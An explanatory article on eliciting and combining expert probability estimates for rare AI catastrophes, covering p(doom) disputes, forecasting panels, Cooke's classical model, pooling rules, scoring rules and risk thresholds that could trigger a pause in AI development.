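# Expert probability estimates for rare AI incidents and their use as triggers for decisions such as a pause

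## What does it mean to give a probability to an AI incident that has rarely or never happened?

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for getting probability judgements from experts when there is too little data. Geologists have used it for earthquake hazards, and engineers have used it for nuclear waste stores. In recent years researchers have applied it, along with several looser methods, to harms from artificial intelligence (AI), some of which have rarely happened and the worst of which have never happened. Governments and AI companies could use the resulting estimates as triggers, meaning conditions set in advance that start a stated action once they are met. The action most often considered is a pause in AI development.

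In September 2026, people argued publicly over such numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, studying whether AI systems will keep to human intentions, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at "&gt;10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that Hubinger was giving his own view, not the company's. He later called the risk from present models low.

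Within days, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of forecasters, published much lower estimates. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The 2050 figure is at most a fifth of Hubinger's, and the gap is wider than the percentages alone show because the panel's forecast covers a broader event and a longer period. The panel counted the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, while Hubinger's estimate was for the death of everyone, and 2050 is about fourteen years after his decade ends.

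People in the field call such figures p(doom), the probability of doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted that "doom" means extinction to some speakers and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. The same article lists estimates of up to 99.99%. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who gives 10% to 20% but says that anyone naming such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Tim Harford, in a *Financial Times* column of 23 September 2026, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He recalled that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague punditry was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline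 and wait. Harford conceded that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is about the death of all humans.

### Frequency and belief

Some probabilities are frequencies. When an insurer gives a driver a 5% chance of a crash this year, it means about one in twenty similar drivers crashed in a typical past year. The similar drivers are the reference class. Their record gives the base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time or use.

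A probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects an event. Bets give the number a concrete meaning. Someone who believes an event is 10% likely should be willing to pay up to €10 for a ticket that is worth €100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This interpretation doesn't require the event to be repeatable, so it can apply to an event that will happen once or never.

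The probability of a rare event has to be read as a degree of belief, because there are too few past cases to give a frequency. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* considers three possible reference classes for AI-caused extinction: animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. It argues that none of them bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. For asteroid strikes, a physical model can make up for the missing cases. The essay concludes that extinction estimates are unfit to guide policy, though it grants that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Smaller AI incidents have a limited record, but a forecaster who uses it must still rely on a belief about how closely the next systems will resemble those of three years ago.

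Degrees of belief have to follow rules, the simplest being that an event cannot be more probable than a wider event that contains it. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of public forecasts from about early 2025, identified one set that broke this rule. On Manifold, a site where users bet mostly with play money, the probability of an AI disaster before 2029 stood at 56% for one killing at least 10,000 people and 55% for one killing at least 1,000. Fewer than fifteen people had traded on either question. Forecasts that follow the rule may still be badly wrong.

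### What a clean record proves

It is tempting to read the absence of an incident as evidence that the risk is small. How much it proves can be worked out. Suppose that an incident of some kind has a constant chance p of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

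(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After ten years without an incident, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.30 incidents a year. Solving the equation exactly gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance of at least one incident in a given year, which is lower than 0.30 because some years could have more than one. Ten years without an incident therefore cannot rule out a kind of incident that happens every three or four years on average. Chatbots built on large language models have been in wide public use for about four years, and four years without an incident give an upper bound of 53% a year. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 years without an incident.

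Counting uses instead of years can still leave a wide range of possible incident rates for a heavily used system. A million uses without an incident give an upper bound of three in a million on the chance of an incident per use. At that rate, a system used a billion times a year would have 3,000 incidents annually.

The bound is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. It also assumes a constant rate, which fits AI poorly because most of a ten-year record concerns systems much weaker than today's. For extinction, the record is even weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included one.

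Waiting would not settle the September dispute either. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of an incident during the decade expects no incident with 90% probability, and one who gives 1% expects none with 99% probability. If none occurs, the result favours the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, American commercial reactors had run for a few hundred reactor-years without a full core melt. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above roughly one in a hundred per reactor-year. The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen, broke the accident into chains of component failures and operator errors. It took failure rates from records where they existed, otherwise relied on expert judgement, and estimated about one core melt in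 20,000 reactor-years. A review group found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Accounts of formal expert elicitation in risk analysis commonly start with this study, and the criticism gave later teams a reason to document how they chose and questioned their experts.

### Pinning down the incident

A usable forecast specifies how severe the event must be, what must cause it, the date by which it must happen, and the resolution criteria, which are the written conditions for deciding whether it has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how each of these affects the estimated probability, using a survey from May and June 2026 in which the same panel answered questions that differed in these respects.

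The probability depends most on how severe the event is. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These two figures are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a condition holds, here a given pace of AI progress. Under rapid progress, the median for the same catastrophe was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if any cause counts.

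The panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not meet the resolution criteria because Anthropic had already released both models. If the question had also covered released models, it might have resolved as "yes" within a week of the survey closing.

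It is similarly unclear which financial losses should count. A reader of the comparison of public forecasts asked whether the roughly $1 trillion shock to technology shares after the Chinese model DeepSeek went viral would count as an AI disaster. The Manifold question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* generally excludes stock-market swings, values each death at $10 million, and requires that the harm follow directly from the AI's own decisions, actions or output. Its creator keeps some discretion, for instance over harm from deepfakes. In a copy from July 2025, traders gave a 71% probability to such an incident by the end of 2030.

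A label such as "catastrophic" is not enough to define an incident, because sources classify the same amount of damage differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts damage above $100 billion as catastrophic, while the Forecasting Research Institute classifies an event of that size as smaller-scale harm.

The time period of an estimate can also change when others repeat it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) replaced the ten-year period in Hubinger's estimate with a 2030 deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his post correctly but made the same change a few lines later. At a constant rate, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, so the change more than doubles the implied annual risk.

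A probability should also be reported with the date of the forecast. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Metaculus forecasters gave 25% in December 2024 and, on a later Metaculus page, 40% in October 2025.

### Ways of asking

An opinion survey asks many people for a number and reports the spread or the median. It is cheap to run and shows what a profession thinks, but respondents may spend only a minute on the question and lose nothing by being wrong. A structured elicitation costs more to run. The organisers choose experts by stated criteria, define the event exactly, brief everyone on the same evidence, ask for reasons, and combine the answers by a rule they fixed beforehand. Some organisers also ask seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, to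 test each expert's judgement.

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions and compete on accuracy as the questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, who are generalists selected for a strong record in past tournaments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. The long-term questions, including those about AI catastrophe, had not, so the tournament has so far measured skill only on shorter-term, more ordinary questions.

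A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. This fails for extinction, because a trader who correctly bets on it won't be alive to collect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone, tried to avoid this problem with a Manifold question that closes in 2027 without an answer, so that traders profit only from changes in the price. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that his question put extinction by 2030 at 13%, while a nearly identical question of the usual kind put it at 5%. The usual kind gives traders an incentive to bet on survival, which may explain part of the difference. Yudkowsky's readers may also be more likely to find his question and to share his views, and the prices alone don't show how much each explanation contributes.

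Hubinger's post was none of these. It was one informed person's stated belief, with no panel or scoring behind it.

### From a score to a trigger

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts and doesn't apply to a single 10% forecast. A forecaster can also be calibrated but of little use, for example by quoting the base rate every time.

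Organisers who want honest forecasts need a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 10% and states 10% expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Stating 30% raises the expected score to 0.13, and stating zero raises it to 0.10. In general, stating p while believing q adds (p − q)² to the expected score. The difference has to be squared because, under a rule that used the plain distance, the same forecaster would expect 0.18 for stating 10% and 0.10 for stating zero. Anyone who thought a disaster unlikely would then get the best expected score by calling it impossible.

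A trigger for a pause can be based on a risk threshold or a capability threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given severity, for instance to no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of an AI-caused event with over 1,000 deaths. A capability threshold specifies something an AI system can do, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Testers can check a capability directly, but for events this rare, applying a risk threshold requires somebody's degree of belief. Capability thresholds also involve judgement, but at an earlier stage, when drafters decide which abilities are dangerous enough to matter.

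Whether a risk threshold triggers a pause also depends on how the incident is defined. Suppose that a government had promised in June 2026 to pause AI development if a panel's median probability of an AI disaster by 2050 exceeded 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median was 62% for a disaster defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which would have started the pause at once. Its median was 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity, which would not have started a pause, and its forecast for that outcome conditional on rapid progress would only have equalled the threshold. The pause under the first definition would have been a false alarm if the true risk was below the level that justifies pausing, but a panel of forecasters cannot determine how much risk of which harm justifies a pause.

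## How do structured protocols turn expert opinions into one probability?

Experts may give different probabilities for the same event because they disagree about the evidence, or because they deferred to a senior colleague, read the question differently or overrated their own knowledge. The four best-known protocols (Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model) are each designed to remove particular errors of this kind. They differ on whether experts should talk to each other and whether every expert's estimate should get equal weight.

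### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone a summary, usually the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and anonymous reasons from those who gave high or low figures. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers change little. The median from the last round is normally the group's estimate.

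When answers are anonymous, a famous expert's name cannot sway the others, and experts can change their positions without embarrassment. In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds, the highest answer was only about twice the lowest.

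Nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth. Experts may move towards the median because they learned something from the reasons given, or simply because it is the median, and the final figures look the same either way. MIT's study of AI risks, mentioned above, used Delphi rounds.

### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts into one room with a trained facilitator. They read a shared file of evidence and practise on an unrelated question. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of the unknown quantity, followed by a median and quartiles. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

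The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, shows the group all the distributions, and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Before the group finalizes this distribution, the facilitator states what it implies, for example a one-in-twenty chance of more than 80 incidents, so that the group can correct it.

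The discussion is meant to catch misunderstandings that an average would hide. If one expert has counted attempted cyberattacks and another only successful ones, their average describes neither. SHELF also avoids using a formula to weight the experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that it remains uncertain how to assign such weights. However, a forceful speaker can sway the whole group, which Delphi prevents by keeping experts anonymous. The result also depends heavily on the facilitator.

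### IDEA

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then see the anonymised answers and discuss the evidence and the question's wording, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these, usually with a plain average.

For a quantity, each estimate has four steps:

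1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in percent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the lower and upper bounds separately makes the expert think about reasons for a low value and then reasons for a high one. Experts are also asked how confident they are that their range contains the true value, because one expert may mean a "plausible" range to contain it half the time and another nearly always. The organisers then widen or narrow all the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 30 to 60 incidents, a best guess of 40, and 60% confidence. To reach 80%, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, giving about 27 to 67. This linear scaling is a convention, and the expert might have given a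 different range if asked for 80% directly.

When the question is whether an event will happen, the experts give a lowest, highest and best probability and skip the confidence step. Researchers have since used IDEA for harms from AI.

### Cooke's classical model

Unlike these procedures, a method that Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out in 1991 tests whether an expert's stated uncertainty deserves trust. Volcanologists relied on it during the long eruption on Montserrat. Cooke wanted to avoid giving full weight to experts who are confident and wrong. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 530 experts and found that about three-quarters failed a standard test of calibration on questions from their own fields.

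The analyst first finds seed questions whose answers the experts do not know. One food-safety panel, for instance, estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The true figure was 200. For each question, each expert states three quantiles, the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into them in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the proportions in which they actually fell over N seed questions. The distance between the two is

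I(s, p) = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

with the sum taken over the four intervals and an empty interval counting as zero. The analyst multiplies this by 2N. For a calibrated expert and many independent questions, the statistic 2N·I(s, p) follows a known curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score, C, is the p-value of the statistic, meaning the chance that a calibrated expert would land at least this far from the expected proportions. A score near zero counts heavily against the expert.

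An expert can score well on calibration while giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information, which is how concentrated the expert's distribution is. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If the expert's k-th interval has probability pₖ and covers a share rₖ of that range, the information score for the question is Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ). The expert's overall score is the average across questions. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 40 and 70 score 0.39, while the narrower set of 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

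An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Some analysts fix the cut-off at 5%. Others optimise it by dropping the worst-calibrated expert, then the next worst, and so on, and keeping whichever remaining group has the best-scoring combined distribution. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) describes this optimisation.

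### Three experts and ten seed questions

In this invented example, three experts answer ten seed questions and the analyst uses a 5% cut-off.

| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2N·I(s, p) | | 1.50 | 3.56 | 10.62 |
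| Calibration | | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Information | | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Calibration × information | | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Weight | | 56% | 44% | 0% |

For Expert A, the statistic is 2 × [1 × ln(1/0.5) + 4 × ln(4/4.5) + 5 × ln(5/4.5)] = 1.50. A calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them, when only one in ten should have. The cut-off therefore removes C from the panel. Even without a cut-off, C would get a weight of only 4%.

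The analyst then applies the weights to the target question. Suppose A's distribution implies a 10% chance of more than 100 incidents next year, B's implies 2% and C's 0.1%. The weighted result is 0.56 × 10% + 0.44 × 2%, or about 6.5%. With equal weights it would be 4.0%.

With only ten questions, luck strongly affects the scores. If one of B's two low misses had landed in the next interval up, B's calibration would have risen from 0.31 to 0.71 and B's weight from 44% to 64%. Even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more times in ten. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, concede that the chi-square curve is a poor approximation with so few questions, but argue that it is good enough to identify the large differences that usually exist between experts.

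### From measured quantities to a one-off event

The classical model scores the quantiles that experts give for measurable quantities. An event such as an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 either happens or does not, so there is no 5% quantile to ask for. An analyst can work around this in two ways, each of which needs an extra assumption.

One way is to turn the event into a quantity, such as the number of deaths from AI-caused accidents in 2030, fit a curve to the expert's quantiles, and read off the chance that the quantity exceeds some limit. For a rare disaster, the limit lies far beyond the expert's 95% quantile, where the expert has given no estimate and the answer depends on which curve the analyst chose. The curves are unreliable even between stated quantiles. Rongen and colleagues took studies in which experts had given five quantiles, removed two, and found that neither of the curves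 they fitted could predict the missing ones.

The other way is to ask for the event's probability directly and apply the weights from the seed questions. This assumes that an expert who is good at putting ranges around measurable quantities is also good at judging whether something unprecedented will happen. Some evidence suggests that skill depends on subject matter. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on both calibration and information when the questions were technical. That supports choosing seed questions from the expert's own field, but it doesn't show whether skill at estimating this year's count of AI incidents carries over to estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

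Breaking the event into steps brings some of the estimates closer to the seed questions used to test experts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend that developers map the path from an AI hazard to the harm and use structured elicitation with calibration to estimate the likelihoods along that path. Some steps, such as how often an attack tool works against a certain kind of network, have measurable counterparts that could supply seed questions, but most of the later steps in a catastrophe do not.

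### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, collected 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. When they scored the combined distributions on the seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 studies. This proves little, because the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* raised that objection to Cooke's earlier comparisons, and also objected that they were scored by calibration times information, the same formula used to set the weights.

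Cross-validation addresses the first objection. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions and tests the result on the others. The decision theorist Robert Clemen was the first to try this, in 2008. He left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended his test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but later found none across 40.

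Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke give the example of a coin to which one expert gives an 80% chance of heads and another gives 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have done equally well, and the weighted forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the remaining tosses an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for the missing tail falls to 32%. The same thing happens whichever toss is left out, so the weighted forecast always looks worse than it was. This bias is real, but the example also shows how far one answer can swing the weights, which a sceptic may find as troubling as the original result.

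Larger tests held back more questions and came out in favour of performance weights:

| Test | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question left out | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all possible splits | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 20% of questions held back | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 20% of questions held back | 49 | 42 |

If the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result as lopsided as 42 out of 49 would occur about twice in ten million tries. The 49 studies include the 33 that Colson and Cooke used, so the two bottom rows are not separate confirmations.

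Performance weights beat equal weights overall only because their distributions were much narrower, which gave them higher information scores. On the questions held back, Cooke and colleagues found an average calibration score of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5, so neither is bad, but equal weights did slightly better. Doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range, which is a large gain for an engineer choosing the height of a dyke. Someone who wants to know whether a small probability is above or below a limit gains less from it, and would be less willing to give up calibration for it. The test is also weak, because holding back 20% of ten questions leaves only two for judging calibration.

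Evidence from other measures only partly answers the second objection. In Eggstaff's 75 million test predictions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. Performance weights also scored better on four of the five calibration measures that Rongen and colleagues compared on the 49 studies. That result is hard to reconcile with the calibration scores on the held-back questions, where equal weights did better.

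Cooke and colleagues also tested more directly the idea behind equal weights, that experts differ only by luck. If that were true, shuffling answers among the members of a panel should produce scores much like the real ones. They shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration should have been higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions for two or three panels, but this happened for 20. They estimated that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, where performance weights would be based on noise.

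Critics have also complained that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert might score better by misstating a belief. Colson and Cooke answer that calibration times information, with a suitable cut-off, is proper in the limit of many seed questions, but a panel with ten questions is far from that limit. Nane and Cooke argue that proper scores such as the Brier score reward honesty without measuring quality. They imagine two forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days given any chance below 50% and on 99% of the days given any chance above 50%. The badly calibrated forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 (lower is better), on a version that doubles the squared error.

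The Brier score is not obviously wrong here. A person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% would choose wrongly on 1% of days with the badly calibrated forecaster and on 25% with the calibrated one. For a trigger, however, Nane and Cooke have a point. A rule that compares a stated probability with a fixed limit depends on that probability being right, and a forecaster who says 45% when the true probability is 1% would set off many pauses.

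The newest criticism is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, yet analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. If an unexpected event shifts all of those values, every expert misses several questions at once and looks far less well calibrated than they are. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated such panels and found that up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that should fail 5%. In three real studies of political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though that estimate changes with the assumed pattern of dependence. In the violence study, all 15 experts scored had calibration below 0.001, yet the optimised weights gave one of them 98% of the total weight.

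In Calleo's simulations, performance weights with an optimised cut-off did about as well on new questions as equal weights, with errors between 5% smaller and 1% larger in most settings. Without a cut-off, performance weights produced errors 13% to 19% smaller than equal weights did. Giving one or two experts nearly all the weight removed most of the benefit of weighting by performance.

A panel on AI would be highly vulnerable to this problem, because the answers to seed questions about benchmark scores, company revenue and reported incidents all depend on how fast AI advances. One year of unexpectedly fast progress could disqualify experts who had judged everything else correctly, and reward those who happened to expect it. An organiser could reduce the risk by adding questions that do not depend on the pace of AI, and by leaving out the cut-off.

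### Pooling small probabilities

Weights determine how much each expert counts, but the organiser still has to choose a rule for combining the answers. For rare events, this choice can matter more than the weights. Suppose three equally weighted experts put the probability of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. Their arithmetic mean is about 3.4%, but their median is 0.1%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying the three experts' odds and taking the cube root gives 0.00223, which converts back to a probability of 0.22%. If a government had promised to pause AI development if the probability exceeded 1%, only the arithmetic mean of the three rules would trigger the pause.

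| Three judgements | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 60% | 43% | 40% | 43% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 20% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.29% |
| 0.0001%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Rules for combining expert estimates give nearly the same result for ordinary probabilities. Their results diverge when the experts disagree by a factor of ten or more, as they do about AI catastrophe. The cross-validation studies don't establish which rule is best in such cases, because they scored distributions for measurable quantities rather than probabilities of rare events.

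The argument for the arithmetic mean is that no one knows which expert is right. If each of the three experts is equally likely to have the correct model, the overall probability is the mean of their estimates. Expected harm is averaged the same way, so a one-in-three chance that the risk is really 10% is alarming even if the other two experts give much lower estimates. The weakness is that the mean of three estimates can never fall below a third of the highest, so a single careless or strategic answer can set off a trigger alone.

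Cooke's model also uses the arithmetic mean, applied to the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their quantiles is simpler but works poorly when the experts disagree. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke report that a calibration test rejected averaged quantiles in 18 of the 33 studies. They also warn against taking the geometric mean of probabilities, noting that it is about 10% for 1% and 99%. That warning does not apply to odds, since the geometric mean of the odds for 1% and 99% converts back to exactly 50%.

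Organisers like the median because one extreme answer has little effect on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 1% and 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 are medians, and they would stay the same if the most worried quarter of the panel doubled its estimates. This protects the result from unfounded extreme estimates, but it also discards anything the most worried quarter knows that the rest of the panel doesn't.

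A less familiar fault of the median is that it can hide a risk on which all the experts agree, if the panel estimates each route to catastrophe separately. For example, three experts might each fear a different route: an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Each gives 10% to the route they fear and 0.1% to each of the other two, and only one route can happen. Every expert then puts the total risk at 10.2%, but the median for each route is 0.1%, and the three medians add up to 0.3%. Using the geometric mean of odds for each route gives a total of about 1.4%. Of the three methods, only the arithmetic mean gives 10.2%.

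The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after the organiser pools their estimates. Suppose a report appears that is ten times as probable if a disaster is coming as if it is not, so each expert should multiply their odds by ten. The geometric mean gives 2.2% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 26% if the organiser pools first and 18% if the experts update first. The geometric mean also treats the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as about as large as the step from 0.1% to 1%, which suits experts who think about rare events in factors of ten.

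That sensitivity to small numbers gives the least worried expert a lot of influence. If one expert answers zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the others believe. Organisers can prevent this by setting a lowest permitted answer, but the result then depends on the floor they choose. If one expert answers zero and the other two say 0.1% and 10%, a floor of one in a million produces a pooled probability of 0.05%, and a floor of one in a billion produces 0.005%.

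## Can probabilities for very rare events be checked?

The rule used to pool experts' estimates can change a panel's estimate of a rare event more than thirtyfold. For ordinary forecasts, an organiser could compare each rule's results with what later happened and keep the rule that did best. For probabilities of 1% or less, this comparison requires far more outcomes than anyone has for AI, and the usual accuracy scores barely change when a forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

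### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the true probability of an incident is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. This error adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question to the expected Brier score. Calling the incident impossible would add just 0.000001. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, over 120 times as much as the 1% forecast does, although 1% is ten times too high and 60% is only a fifth too high. If a tournament averages Brier scores over rare and ordinary events, the ranking depends almost entirely on the ordinary ones.

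Luck also makes it hard to tell a better forecaster, who says 0.1%, from one who says 1%. Each time no incident happens, the better forecaster's Brier score is ahead by 0.000099. When an incident does happen, it is behind by 0.0179, which cancels the gains from about 180 questions.

A logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, penalises errors of ratio more heavily. Under this rule, saying 1% instead of 0.1% costs about a third as much as saying 60% instead of 50%. However, changing the rule does not add evidence. A question that passes without an incident had a probability of 0.999 according to one forecaster and 0.99 according to the other, so it favours 0.1% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.009. For the evidence to reach 20 to 1, the number of such questions, n, must satisfy

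(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

which gives n ≈ 331. For smaller probabilities, the penalty shrinks and the number of questions grows:

| True probability | Stated probability | Brier loss per question | Questions without an event needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | about 31 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | about 330 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00000081 | about 3,300 |

Even if 0.1% is the correct probability, there is a 28% chance of at least one incident in 331 questions. If one incident occurs, it takes about 585 questions without an incident, instead of about 330, to favor 0.1% by 20 to 1.

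The questions must also be independent. Asking about the same catastrophe once a year would take more than three centuries. Asking 331 questions about AI in one year would be quicker, but the answers would largely depend on the pace of AI progress, as they do for seed questions about AI, so they would not be independent.

### Wrong tails

Forecasts of quantities have a related problem. If a panel forecasts the cost of next year's worst AI incident as a distribution, the chance of a catastrophe depends on the tail, the part that covers extreme values. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail.

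This is compatible with the definition of a proper scoring rule, which gives the true distribution the best expected score, because the true distribution's advantage can be arbitrarily small. If someone changes the correct forecast only above the cost that one incident in 10,000 exceeds, the original and altered forecasts will score almost the same on nearly every incident. If the change starts at the cost that one incident in a million exceeds, the expected difference is even smaller, although the altered forecast may be badly wrong about the worst cases. Allen and colleagues prove that combining several scoring rules does not solve the problem. Rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes have the same weakness.

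They propose checking the tail separately, in two parts. The analyst picks a high level t and compares how often outcomes exceed it with the average probability that the forecasts gave to exceeding it. This measures occurrence, and the ratio should be close to 1. To measure severity, the analyst takes each outcome y above t and calculates

Z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

where F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome is y or less. If the forecasts describe severity correctly, the values of Z spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the extreme outcomes were worse than the forecasts implied.

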